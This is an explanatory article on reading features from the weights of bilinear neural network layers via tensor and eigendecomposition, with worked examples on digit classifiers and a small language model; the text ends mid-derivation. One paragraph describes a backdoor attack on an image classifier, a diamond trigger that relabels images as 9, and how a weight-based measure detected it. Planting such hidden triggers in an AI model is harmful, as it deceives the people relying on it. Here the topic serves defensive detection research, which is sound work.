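# Reading features from the weights of polynomial neural networks with tensor decompositions

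## Background: polynomial layers and the tensor that describes them

A neural network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by matrices of learned numbers, called weights, and usually applies a nonlinear operation to the result. The intermediate lists of numbers computed for a particular input are called activations. Training sets the weights automatically, and for most networks nobody knows in any detail what computation they carry out. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what that computation is.

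Most researchers in the field run a network on a large dataset, record its activations and look for patterns. If a layer only multiplies and adds, each of its outputs is a polynomial in its inputs, and researchers can compute the polynomial's coefficients exactly from the weights. The coefficients form a three-way array of numbers (a tensor), which standard methods of linear algebra factor into simpler pieces. These pieces include directions in the layer's input space, which a researcher can inspect, without running the network, as candidates for the features the layer detects.

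The layer at the centre of this work is the bilinear layer:

y = D(Lx ⊙ Rx)

Here x is the input vector, L and R are matrices that each turn x into r hidden numbers, ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and D combines the r products into the output y. Bilinear layers can replace the feed-forward layers, or MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons), of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. In *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, Sharkey (2023) pointed out that MLPs hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters and proposed bilinear layers as a version that is easier to study.

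### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, together with the direction in activation space that carries it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives "mentions a dog" as an example of such a property. In the usual model, an activation vector is a weighted sum x = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ, where wᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is its strength on the current input. Neurons, the individual coordinates of this vector, tend to respond to several unrelated kinds of input, which is called polysemanticity. This defeated early researchers' hope that each neuron would be one feature. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) concludes from this and similar evidence that networks do not naturally divide along neurons, attention heads or layers.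 Researchers therefore look for directions instead. A direction found by factoring a matrix is only a candidate feature, because the algebra does not guarantee that it matches a property anyone could name.

Superposition occurs when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually orthogonal directions, so some feature directions must overlap, and a readout along one of them also picks up a little of the others. Shi and colleagues call this interference. It does little harm as long as features are sparse, meaning rarely active at the same time. Suppose two non-negative features share a single dimension, one raising its value and the other lowering it. If they almost never occur together, keeping only the positive values recovers the first feature almost perfectly, and keeping only the negative values and flipping their sign recovers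 the second. The best linear readout explains only half of the variance. Several standard tensor decompositions return only orthogonal directions, so they cannot return overlapping feature directions as they are.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network trained to undo superposition. It converts an activation vector x into a much longer vector z in which most entries are zero, then rebuilds x as a sum of dictionary directions weighted by the entries of z. It is trained to rebuild x accurately from few active entries, and the resulting dictionary directions are the estimated features. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes the now-standard method, which is to sample activations from a language model, train the autoencoder on them, take its weights as a feature dictionary, and score how well a verbal description of each feature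 predicts its activity. The features scored higher than single neurons and the directions from other matrix decompositions. SAEs have been the reference point since then, but Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values come close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the network uses a given direction.

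All of this depends on a dataset, so a method that needs none is appealing. Activations reveal only what the chosen inputs trigger. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, show the problem with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that responds to a secret trigger. While training a classifier of house-number digits, they stamped a small black diamond on a tenth of the images and relabelled those images as 9. Similarity measures computed on clean images missed the resulting change in the network, but a measure computed from the weight tensor detected it and traced it to the attacked class. This measure works because the tensor's coefficients describe the network's behaviour on every possible input. It compares whole networks and extracts no features, but the same reasoning applies to feature extraction.

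A second attraction of working from the weights is that they can reveal how a layer builds features from its input, whereas an SAE only lists the features present in the layer's output. *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) makes this its main criticism of activation-based work. It also suggests that an exact account of the weights might one day allow researchers to prove bounds on a layer's outputs, by measuring how much weight an explanation leaves out. The drawback of working without data is that weights alone don't indicate which inputs actually occur, so a large coefficient may belong to a combination that no real input produces.

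### Why a ReLU layer resists, and a bilinear layer does not

ReLU, the most familiar nonlinear operation, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 1), where each input is either 0 or 1. If x₃ is 0, the output is 1 when x₁ and x₂ are both 1, and 0 when only one of them is. If all three inputs are 1, the output is 0. The contribution of the pair (x₁, x₂) therefore depends on x₃, and in a real layer it depends on thousands of other inputs too.

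Sharkey states the difficulty more generally. We can write a ReLU layer as ReLU(Wx) = m(x) ⊙ Wx, where m(x) is a list of ones and zeros that switches each unit on or off. To understand the layer, we would need to understand how the features in the input determine m(x). But the only general way to obtain m(x) is to compute Wx and look at the signs, so the explanation is circular because it requires running the layer it is meant to explain.

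In a bilinear layer the switch is itself a linear function of the input. Lx takes the place of m(x), and Rx takes the place of Wx. Write the input as a sum of features, x = Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ, with directions dᵢ and strengths aᵢ, and multiply out:

Lx ⊙ Rx = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼ (Ldᵢ ⊙ Rdⱼ)

Each pair of features contributes a fixed vector, Ldᵢ ⊙ Rdⱼ, scaled by the product of the two features' strengths. A third feature adds new terms but doesn't change the existing ones, so one can study the pairs separately and add up the results. Sharkey calls such a layer "additively pairwise nonlinear" and places it between linear layers, in which features do not interact, and fully nonlinear ones such as ReLU layers, in which all the features can interact at once.

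Adding an activation function back removes this exactness. Most current language models use gated layers of the form D(σ(Lx) ⊙ Rx), which differ from the bilinear layer only in the nonlinear function σ on one branch. Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026) note in *Tensor Methods for Language Models* that no tensor of this kind exists for such a layer. One can stack its three weight matrices into a three-way array and factor that, as people do for compression, but applying the array to the input does not give the layer's output. Exact analysis therefore requires a model trained with bilinear layers from the start or converted to them afterwards.

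### From weights to interaction matrices

Consider one hidden unit, number h. Let lₕ and rₕ be the h-th rows of L and R, written as column vectors. The unit computes the product of two weighted sums of the input, and that product rearranges into a matrix sandwiched between two copies of x:

(lₕᵀx)(rₕᵀx) = xᵀ(lₕrₕᵀ)x

The matrix lₕrₕᵀ has one entry for every pair of inputs, and the entry in row i and column j multiplies xᵢxⱼ in the unit's value. Stacking these matrices for all r hidden units gives a three-way array with entries Bₕᵢⱼ = LₕᵢRₕⱼ. This array describes the hidden units completely, but putting it in a convenient form for analysis takes three more steps, all of them exact.

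The first is to fold in the output matrix D. Hidden units are an internal detail of the layer, and what matters downstream is the output y. Since output k is a weighted sum of the hidden units, its matrix is the same weighted sum of their matrices:

Mₖ = Σₕ Dₖₕ lₕrₕᵀ, so that yₖ = xᵀMₖx

The stacked array now has entries Tₖᵢⱼ = Σₕ DₖₕLₕᵢRₕⱼ, with one side for outputs and two for inputs.

Many layers add biases, so the hidden units compute (Lx + b) ⊙ (Rx + c), and the result contains constant and linear terms as well as quadratic ones. We can absorb these biases by putting a 1 in front of the input, x̃ = (1, x), and attaching them to the weight matrices as an extra first column, L̃ = [b, L] and R̃ = [c, R]. Then L̃x̃ = Lx + b and R̃x̃ = Rx + c, so the layer has the bias-free form with one more input dimension. We can also absorb a bias added after D. Because the first entry of x̃ is always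 1, adding the constant to the top-left entry of output k's matrix adds that constant to yₖ. Pearce and colleagues mostly trained without biases, which did not harm performance in their experiments.

The last step is to symmetrise. Any square matrix M splits in exactly one way into a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part:

M = Q + A, with Q = ½(M + Mᵀ) and A = ½(M − Mᵀ)

The antisymmetric part satisfies Aᵀ = −A. Now xᵀAx is a single number, and a number equals its own transpose, so

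xᵀAx = (xᵀAx)ᵀ = xᵀAᵀx = −xᵀAx

The antisymmetric part's contribution to the output equals its own negative, so it is zero for every input and we can drop that part. The symmetric matrix Q that remains is the interaction matrix, and the stack of interaction matrices for all outputs is the layer tensor.

The simplest example is a layer that multiplies its two inputs, y = x₁x₂. One hidden unit is enough, with l = (1, 0), r = (0, 1) and D = 1. Before symmetrising, the matrix is lrᵀ = [[0, 1], [0, 0]], which assigns the whole coefficient to the ordered pair (1, 2). Averaging it with its transpose gives

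Q = [[0, ½], [½, 0]]

and xᵀQx = ½x₁x₂ + ½x₂x₁ = x₁x₂, as it should. The discarded part, [[0, ½], [−½, 0]], gives ½x₁x₂ − ½x₂x₁ = 0. The zeros on the diagonal of Q mean that neither input has any effect by itself.

With biases the same procedure gives a slightly larger matrix. Take y = (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 2), which multiplies out to x₁x₂ + 2x₁ + x₂ + 2. With x̃ = (1, x₁, x₂), the two extended weight vectors are (1, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1), and the interaction matrix is

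Q = [[2, 1, ½], [1, 0, ½], [½, ½, 0]]

The top-left entry is the constant. The rest of the first row holds half of each linear coefficient, and the rest of the first column holds the other half. The lower-right block is the earlier matrix for x₁x₂. Because one matrix contains the constant, linear and quadratic effects, factoring it handles all three together.

Symmetrising is useful for two reasons. First, a symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues and orthogonal eigenvectors, which the simplest of the decompositions relies on. Second, many different settings of L, R and D compute the same function, and symmetrising gives them all the same tensor. For instance, one can reorder the hidden units, swap a row of L with the matching row of R, or double one row and halve the other. The weights can also differ in less obvious ways. The product x₁x₂ equals ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)², so a layer with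 two hidden units can compute it using L = R = [[1, 1], [1, −1]] and D = [¼, −¼]. These weights look nothing like those of the one-unit version, but the interaction matrix is again [[0, ½], [½, 0]]. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues show that two bilinear layers compute the same function exactly when their symmetrised tensors are equal, and that the same correspondence holds for polynomials of higher degree. The layer tensor therefore doesn't depend on which of the equivalent weight settings training reached.

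We often want to study a weighted sum of outputs rather than a single output. Examples include the logit of a word in a language model (its score before conversion to a probability) and the difference between the scores of two classes. Let the output direction u be the vector of weights. The weighted sum is then uᵀy = xᵀQᵤx, where Qᵤ = Σₖ uₖQₖ combines the slices of the layer tensor with the same weights. Suppose the toy layer had a second output, x₁², with matrix [[1, 0], [0, 0]]. Then u = (1, 1) would give Qᵤ = [[1, ½], [½, 0]], the matrix of x₁² + x₁x₂.

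One can compute Qᵤ without building the tensor by averaging the matrix M = Lᵀ diag(Dᵀu) R with its transpose. Here diag(Dᵀu) is the matrix with the entries of Dᵀu on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Avoiding the full tensor matters because its size grows with the cube of the layer's width. For a bilinear layer as wide as those of LLaMA-3-8B, an open language model with 4,096 dimensions, Tarasov and colleagues give its size as about 69 billion entries. The three weight matrices that generate the tensor have about 176 million entries in total, and one interaction matrix has about 17 million.

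### Where the idea came from

The bilinear layer entered language modelling for reasons unrelated to interpretability. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested eight kinds of feed-forward layer in the same 12-layer transformer, at equal parameter count and computation. Shazeer traces the bilinear variant to a 2007 paper by Andriy Mnih and Geoffrey Hinton. It reached a log-perplexity of 1.648 on held-out text (lower is better), compared with 1.677 for the ReLU baseline and 1.633 and 1.636 for the two best gated layers. Shazeer had no explanation for the gated layers' success and attributed it to "divine benevolence".

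Sharkey saw that the variant without an activation function was also the one that a tensor can describe exactly. The 2023 note is theoretical and reports no experiments. It was motivated by the concern that if a network can store exponentially many features in superposition, listing them all is hopeless. But one can understand a program by reading its code, without listing everything it might do. Similarly, one might understand a layer through the rules by which it builds output features from simpler ones, an idea Sharkey labelled speculative. Sharkey suggested starting by looking at the tensor's largest coefficients, applying a higher-order singular value decomposition (HOSVD) to it, or checking which output features a given input feature modifies most.

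Pearce and colleagues, including Sharkey, turned the proposal into working procedures and tested them on small image classifiers and on language models of up to 16 layers. Few others have followed. In an August 2026 survey of tensor methods at seven stages of a language model's life cycle, Tarasov and colleagues rank interpretability as the least developed stage after tokenization, for which they found no tensor work. They count three substantive works on interpretability, of which only the bilinear study by Pearce and colleagues reads anything from fixed weights. PolySAE learns its features from activations, using a sparse autoencoder with quadratic and cubic terms added to the decoder. TensorLens rewrites an entire transformer as a single tensor, but that tensor changes with every input.

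The count is a little low because it omits two works. One is the similarity measure of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues, who also replace softmax attention with a polynomial version so that stacks of layers stay polynomial throughout. The other is *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026), which applies the same algebra to an autoencoder with quadratic latents, whose geometry one can analyse from the weights. Still, few researchers work in this area. Thomas Dooms, for example, co-authored both the bilinear study and the paper on the similarity measure. Agreement between papers in this area is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

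### Three ways to factor the tensor

How to factor the tensor depends on which features one already knows. Pearce and colleagues begin with the easiest case, in which feature dictionaries exist for both the input and the output of the layer. One can then rewrite the tensor in terms of those features and read off how strongly each pair of input features drives each output feature. This requires no factoring, but the dictionaries usually come from sparse autoencoders, so the analysis again depends on a dataset. If only an output direction is known, an eigendecomposition of its interaction matrix finds the input directions that matter for it. If no features are known, one has to factor the whole tensor.

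*Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks* (Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel, 2025) reviews the two main ways to decompose the whole tensor, Tucker decomposition and CP decomposition. Stable algorithms based on the ordinary singular value decomposition compute a Tucker decomposition efficiently, but the result is not unique, because one can rotate the directions, adjust the core tensor to compensate, and rebuild the same tensor. The weights therefore don't determine which set of directions to read as features, and HOSVD picks one by convention. A CP decomposition is unique under mild conditions, apart from the order and scaling of its terms. It can also have more terms than the space has dimensions, which suits features in superposition. However, computing one is NP-hard in general, and in practice people rely on local optimisation.

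| Decomposition | What it needs | What it returns | Is the result unique? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigendecomposition | The layer tensor and one output direction u | Orthogonal input directions, each with a signed eigenvalue that weights its squared contribution to the output along u | Yes, up to sign, if no two eigenvalues are equal |
| Tucker, usually computed by HOSVD | The layer tensor | One set of directions per side of the tensor, and a core tensor of the strengths with which they combine | Not without a convention such as HOSVD's |
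| CP | The layer tensor and a number of terms | A list of terms, each with one output vector and two input vectors, which need not be orthogonal to those of other terms | Yes under mild conditions, up to order and scaling |

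## Eigendecomposition for a chosen output direction

For a single output direction u, the layer tensor reduces to one symmetric matrix Q, and the layer's output along u is xᵀQx. With 300 inputs, Q has 90,000 entries, too many to read one by one. Eigendecomposition rewrites Q exactly as a list of input directions, each with a number that gives its strength. If only a few of these numbers are large, a researcher can look at those few directions instead of the individual entries. Pearce and colleagues built most of their analysis on this step.

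### The procedure

An eigenvector of Q is a nonzero vector v that Q only scales, so Qv = λv. The scaling factor λ is the eigenvalue.

1. Choose the output direction u. For an image classifier, the natural choice is the vector of weights that turns the layer's output into the score of one class.
2. Multiply the layer tensor by u along its output side. This gives the interaction matrix Q = Σₖ uₖQₖ.
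3. Diagonalise Q with any standard linear algebra library. This gives real eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d and orthogonal eigenvectors v₁, …, v_d, each scaled to length 1.
4. Sort the eigenvectors by |λ|. A direction with a positive eigenvalue can only raise the output along u, and a direction with a negative eigenvalue can only lower it.
5. Keep the first k eigenvectors and drop the rest.
6. Map the eigenvectors back to the network's original input. If an embedding matrix E turns the pixels p of an image into the layer's input x = Ep, then vᵀx = (Eᵀv)ᵀp. The vector Eᵀv has one weight per pixel, so one can display it as a picture.

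Step 3 relies on the spectral theorem, by which every real symmetric matrix is a weighted sum of the outer products of its eigenvectors:

Q = Σᵢ λᵢvᵢvᵢᵀ

Putting this into the formula for the output gives

xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ(xᵀvᵢ)(vᵢᵀx) = Σᵢ λᵢ(vᵢᵀx)²

The original expression had a term for every pair of inputs. The new one has one term per eigenvector and no cross terms, so one can study the contributions separately and add them up. Pearce and colleagues call each term λᵢ(vᵢᵀx)² the activation of its eigenvector.

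To see why one should sort by |λ|, suppose we want to approximate Q with a single direction, as c·vvᵀ with v of length 1. The squared error, summed over all entries of the matrix, is

‖Q − c·vvᵀ‖² = ‖Q‖² − 2c·vᵀQv + c²

The best choice of c is vᵀQv, which leaves a squared error of ‖Q‖² − (vᵀQv)². This error is smallest when v is the eigenvector with the largest |λ|, because that v maximizes |vᵀQv|. The Eckart–Young theorem extends this result to any number of directions. No matrix of rank k is closer to Q than the one built from the k eigenvectors with the largest |λ|, and its squared error is the sum of the discarded λᵢ². For any input x, dropping the remaining terms changes the output by at most |λₖ₊₁|·‖x‖².

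*Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) describes the interaction matrices as Hessians, the matrices of second derivatives that measure curvature. The Hessian of xᵀQx is 2Q, which has the same eigenvectors as Q, so the top eigenvectors are the directions along which the output curves most sharply. A direction with a large eigenvalue still contributes little if real inputs are nearly perpendicular to it.

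### The spectrum of x₁x₂

The interaction matrix of y = x₁x₂ is Q = [[0, ½], [½, 0]]. Its eigenvalues solve λ² − ¼ = 0, so they are +½ and −½. The eigenvectors are v₊ = (1, 1)/√2 and v₋ = (1, −1)/√2, and the formula above becomes

x₁x₂ = ½·((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² − ½·((x₁ − x₂)/√2)² = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Contribution of v₊ | Contribution of v₋ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
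| (1, 0) | ¼ | −¼ | 0 |
| (0, 1) | ¼ | −¼ | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | −1 | −1 |

For inputs of 0 and 1, the product is a logical AND. This is about the simplest interaction a layer can compute, yet the decomposition splits it into two directions with eigenvalues of opposite sign. When only x₁ is on, v₊ contributes ¼ and v₋ contributes −¼, so the output is 0. Looking at v₊ alone would wrongly suggest that x₁ raises the output by itself. Truncation doesn't help, because the two eigenvalues are equal in magnitude. Keeping only v₊ outputs ¼ instead of 0 for the input (1, 0).

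Each hidden unit of a bilinear layer computes a product (lᵀx)(rᵀx), whose symmetric matrix has at most two nonzero eigenvalues, ½(lᵀr + ‖l‖‖r‖) and ½(lᵀr − ‖l‖‖r‖). Their eigenvectors point along the sum and the difference of l and r after both are scaled to the same length. Unless l and r are parallel, one eigenvalue is positive and the other negative.

Replacing v by −v leaves (vᵀx)² unchanged, so the sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary and only the sign of its eigenvalue is meaningful. For the same reason, an eigenvector responds equally to opposite inputs. In the example, v₊ contributes 1 for both (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Pixels are never negative, but squaring has a related effect on images. If an eigenvector has positive weights in one region and negative weights in another, bright pixels in either region alone activate it, while bright pixels in both cancel out. Similarly, v₋ contributes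 −¼ when exactly one input is on and nothing when both are, which is the pattern of an exclusive or (XOR).

### Digits and clothing

Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, first tried the method on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing), two standard sets of small greyscale images. Their network converted each image into 300 numbers with a linear embedding, applied one bilinear layer, and computed ten class scores with a linear output matrix. Using each class's output weights as u gave one interaction matrix per class. They trained the network with added noise and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) because both made the eigenvectors easier to read.

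Many of the eigenvectors were recognisable pictures. For the digits 0, 2, 3 and 6 they resembled the whole digit, and for 4 and 5 they emphasised parts of it. For clothing they emphasised smaller regions, such as the neck and sleeves of a pullover or the gap between trouser legs. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg chose which eigenvectors to display by their average activation on real images, which requires data and, they note, favours complete-looking shapes. The eigenvector with the highest average activation often also had the largest or second-largest eigenvalue, so sorting by eigenvalue, which requires only the weights, would have given similar but not identical pictures.

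The later study by Pearce and colleagues examined individual digits more closely. Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues for the digit 5 were non-negligible. The two strongest positive eigenvectors detected the horizontal stroke at the top of the 5, in slightly different positions, and the next two detected the bottom segment. The negative eigenvectors were harder to interpret, but they mostly responded to signs that the image showed another digit, such as an upward curve at the top right. Similarly, the top negative eigenvector for 4 covered the stroke that would turn a 4 into a 9.

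These negative directions can determine how the network classifies a digit. One badly drawn 5 received about equal positive contributions for 5, 6 and 8, and the network classified it correctly because the negative contributions were weakest for 5. A 2 with a straight top stroke and a steep slant activated the top eigenvector for 7 more than the eigenvectors for 2, and the network misclassified it as a 7.

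The earlier paper's results for the digit 1 show why one should not read an eigenvector in isolation. The three images that most activated the top positive eigenvector were all 4s. The top negative eigenvector responds to a horizontal line in the middle of the image, which a 4 has and a 1 lacks, so Pearce and colleagues expect it to cancel the mistake. The product x₁x₂ also pairs a positive eigenvector with a negative one. The second positive eigenvector for 1 mixes two patterns, with a 1 at one slant in its positive part and a 1 at another slant in its negative part. Both slants activate it because the input's projection onto the eigenvector is squared.

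Pearce and colleagues measured how much the small eigenvalues matter by deleting them and testing the network again. In the earlier paper, keeping only 10 of the 300 eigenvectors for each digit lowered accuracy by less than 1%, and the drop shrank roughly exponentially as they kept more. In the later study, keeping only a handful for each digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. For this task, a few directions found from the weights alone account for nearly all of the layer's useful behaviour.

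They also checked whether networks trained from different random starting points arrive at the same eigenvectors. They measured this by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the later study, the top eigenvectors of different runs had a similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, with higher values for larger networks. The earlier paper used a more lenient test, which compared each eigenvector with its best match at any position in the other network's list. The similarity was about 0.9 for the top five or so eigenvectors of networks of equal size, but only 0.5 to 0.6 between a network of width 300 and one of width 30. Two random directions in a space of 784 pixels typically have a similarity of about 0.04, so chance does not explain the agreement. However, any two smooth patterns in the middle of an image overlap more than random directions do, so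 part of the agreement may come from the images.

Outside this group, Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, repeated the procedure on both datasets. They wanted to restore an activation function, for better performance, while keeping the eigenvectors readable. In their layer, the Lx branch stays linear and each entry z of Rx passes through a function, which is (z − 0.01)/(1 + 0.5z) for positive z and the mirror image for negative z. The top eigenvectors again resembled digits and clothes. Averaged over five runs, their similarity to those of a bilinear network was about 0.95, and the similarity of less important eigenvectors never fell below 0.5. However, the decomposition is no longer exact, because the function is close to z when z is small but levels off near 2 when z is large. The interaction matrix therefore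 describes the layer well only for inputs that keep Rx small.

### Overlapping features and tied eigenvalues

Eigenvectors of the same interaction matrix are always orthogonal, while the features a network uses may not be. Suppose an output is the sum of two squared features,

y = (aᵀx)² + (bᵀx)², with a = (1, 0) and b = (½, √3/2)

so that a and b are 60 degrees apart. The interaction matrix is aaᵀ + bbᵀ, which is about [[1.25, 0.43], [0.43, 0.75]], with eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5. The top eigenvector lies halfway between a and b, at 30 degrees to each, and the other is perpendicular to it. Neither one matches a or b. The decomposition reproduces the output exactly, yet someone who read the two eigenvectors as features would get both of them wrong.

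Neuroscientists ran into this problem before machine-learning researchers did. They use quadratic functions to approximate how cells in the visual cortex respond to images, and they have long displayed the eigenvectors as the patterns a cell prefers. Berkes and Wiskott (2006), in *On the Analysis and Interpretation of Inhomogeneous Quadratic Forms as Receptive Fields*, examined what such pictures mean. Leaving out constant and linear terms, one can write any quadratic function as

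xᵀQx = ‖A₊x‖² − ‖A₋x‖²

where the rows of A₊ are the eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues, each multiplied by √λ, and the rows of A₋ are those with negative eigenvalues, each multiplied by √|λ|. Rotating a vector does not change its length. One can therefore multiply A₊ by any rotation, and A₋ by any other, and the function stays the same. The rows of the rotated matrices are different directions that explain the output equally well. In the example above, a and b are one such set and the scaled eigenvectors are another, so nobody could recover a and b from Q alone. Eigenvectors are the set in which all the directions are orthogonal. That makes them convenient, but it is no evidence that the network treats them as separate features.

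Berkes and Wiskott illustrated this with functions they had learned from moving views of natural images. The eigenvectors of one function were at least easier to read than its directions after a random rotation, which looked less orderly but still had stripes of recognisable orientation and spacing.

Even the eigenvectors are not always well determined. If two eigenvalues are equal, any rotation of their eigenvectors within the plane they span gives another valid pair. If the eigenvalues are nearly equal, a tiny change in the weights can turn the pair a long way. For instance, the matrix [[1.01, 0], [0, 1]] has eigenvectors along the two axes, and raising the off-diagonal entries from 0 to 0.01 turns both by about 32 degrees. Two training runs could thus learn almost the same function and still disagree about its eigenvectors. (The eigenvectors of x₁x₂ do not have this problem. Their eigenvalues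 are equal in size but opposite in sign, so only the choice of which one to keep in a truncation is arbitrary.)

The two largest eigenvalues of a function that Berkes and Wiskott call unit 4 were nearly equal, at 6.56 and 6.54. Their eigenvectors were two patches of stripes, identical except for a shift of a quarter of a cycle. Each eigenvector alone looks like a detector for stripes in one exact position, but together they respond almost equally to stripes in any position, because the squares of a sine and a cosine add up to 1. Many cells in the visual cortex respond this way. The meaningful object is therefore the plane spanned by the two eigenvectors, and the choice of axes within it matters little. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* also argues for studying such multi-dimensional structures instead of isolated directions.

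Berkes and Wiskott go further and advise against displaying most eigenvectors as patterns at all. In their view, only those with the largest positive and the largest negative eigenvalue describe something the function looks for. The others describe ways of altering the best input. If we start from v₁ and turn by an angle α towards vᵢ, keeping the input's length at r, the output is

r²(λ₁cos²α + λᵢsin²α)

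so it falls slowly when λᵢ is close to λ₁. An eigenvector that looks like noise on its own may, when added to the best input, bend a line or shift it sideways. Pearce and colleagues nevertheless read several eigenvectors per digit as strokes. Both readings are legitimate, but they answer different questions. The terms λᵢ(vᵢᵀx)² show how the output on a given image breaks down, while the formula with α shows which changes to an ideal image the output tolerates. Even the ideal image may be unlike anything the system normally receives, as Berkes and Wiskott warn.

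Biases complicate the search for the best input. If we absorb them by prepending a constant 1 to x, the eigenvectors are no longer valid inputs, because the first entry must stay at 1. Berkes and Wiskott keep the linear term separate and write the function as ½xᵀHx + fᵀx + c. The direction of the best input then depends on its length, shifting from f for short inputs to the top eigenvector of H for long ones. For lengths in between, they find the best input by searching over a single number.

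Training images can also spread one feature over several eigenvectors. When Pearce and colleagues shifted the digits by up to 7 pixels in each direction during training, the same pattern appeared in several eigenvectors at different positions, and the number of important eigenvalues rose. They had suggested in the earlier paper that some eigenvectors make sense only in combination with others that are often active at the same time. They expect the restriction to orthogonal directions to do the most harm when many eigenvalues are large. The restriction applies only within one output direction, and the eigenvectors for different digits overlap.

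A theoretical argument in favour of eigenvectors comes from Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*. They assume that training moves Q smoothly towards a fixed target matrix Q* by shrinking the squared difference between them. They also assume that Q lines up with the singular vectors of Q* early on, as it tends to when training starts from small weights. The singular vectors of a symmetric matrix are its eigenvectors, up to sign. Under these assumptions, the strength cᵢ of each direction follows its own equation,

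dcᵢ/dt = −(aᵢ² + bᵢ²)(cᵢ − sᵢ)

where sᵢ is the target strength and aᵢ and bᵢ measure how strongly the two weight matrices already represent the direction. No term connects one direction to another, so each is learned independently, and Nema and colleagues argue that one could remove a direction without disturbing the rest. This would make eigenvectors natural units of learning. But a real network learns from data rather than from a known Q*, and it has many outputs that share the same hidden units. Even under ideal conditions, the independent units are the eigenvectors of the target. In the example with a and b, training would separately learn the direction halfway between them and its perpendicular.

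### A hidden labelling rule

It is hard to tell whether a digit classifier's eigenvectors are correct, because nobody knows its true features. A puzzle with a known answer allows a better test. In 2023, Stephen Casper trained a small convolutional network to sort MNIST digits into two groups by a secret rule and challenged others to recover the rule from the network. The network classified 95.58% of test images correctly.

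Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023), in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges EIS VII*, solved the challenge with data-based methods. They ran the network on the digits, plotted the activity of a layer of 200 neurons and saw that the points formed a V. They then generated images that strongly activated each neuron and found that 48 neurons detected a particular 1, while 31 detected its negative, with light and dark exchanged. This 1 was an image that Casper had supplied as a hint. After some trial and error, they found a rule that assigns an image to one class if it is similar enough to either the 1 or its negative, and to the other class otherwise. The rule agreed with the network on 96.2% of the images.

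Casper's network was not bilinear, so Pearce and colleagues could not decompose it and instead trained a bilinear network on the same task. They chose u to give the difference between the two output scores, the only quantity that affects the decision. The interaction matrix consistently had a single large positive eigenvalue, with all the others at or close to zero, and its eigenvector was a picture of the 1. An image resembling the 1 matches the positive part of the picture, and one resembling its negative matches the negative part. Either match raises the output because the match is squared. The two eigenvectors with smaller eigenvalues seemed to fit accidents of the training images, and they disappeared when the network was regularised more strongly.

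The method thus revealed the rule with no images and no hint. It was also an unusually favourable case. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn measured the similarity of an image to the 1, relative to a uniform grey, with a single score s, and they assigned the image to the first group if s lay outside the band from −17,305 to −7,762. That is the same as requiring

(s + 12,533.5)² > 4,771.5²

Apart from the constants, the rule is the square of the input's projection onto one direction, which is the form of a single eigenvector's contribution to the output. A rule that depended on several overlapping patterns would have been a harder test. Unlike the digit classifiers, this network benefited greatly from biases, because expanding the square gives a term in s as well as one in s², and a bilinear layer without biases cannot compute the linear term.

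### The word "swim" and the choice of u

Changing u changes the interaction matrix and its eigenvectors. If we add x₁² to the output x₁x₂, the eigenvalues move from ±0.5 to about 1.21 and −0.21, and the top eigenvector turns from 45 degrees to 22.5 degrees above the x₁ axis. Each set of eigenvectors describes a different output, so neither is more correct.

The choice of output direction u is less obvious in a language model than in a digit classifier. Pearce and colleagues explored it in their earlier paper with a one-layer transformer of 22 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written children's stories. They wanted to know what makes the model predict the word "swim", for which the natural choice of u is the word's unembedding, the vector of weights that computes its logit. They computed the eigenvectors from the weights without data. Because the eigenvectors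 of a language model aren't pictures, they interpreted them by searching the stories for the passages that activated each eigenvector most and marking how much each word contributed.

With this u, several eigenvectors had more to do with grammar than with swimming. One positive eigenvector responded to the phrase "love to", which almost any verb can follow. A negative one responded to the unfinished contraction "let's", where no verb would fit. This makes sense because the score for "swim" rises wherever a verb is likely, but the aim was to find features related to swimming itself.

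They therefore subtracted the average unembedding of nine other verbs: run, climb, eat, see, smell, walk, fly, sit and sleep. The interaction matrix becomes

Q = Q_swim − (1/9)(Q_run + Q_climb + … + Q_sleep)

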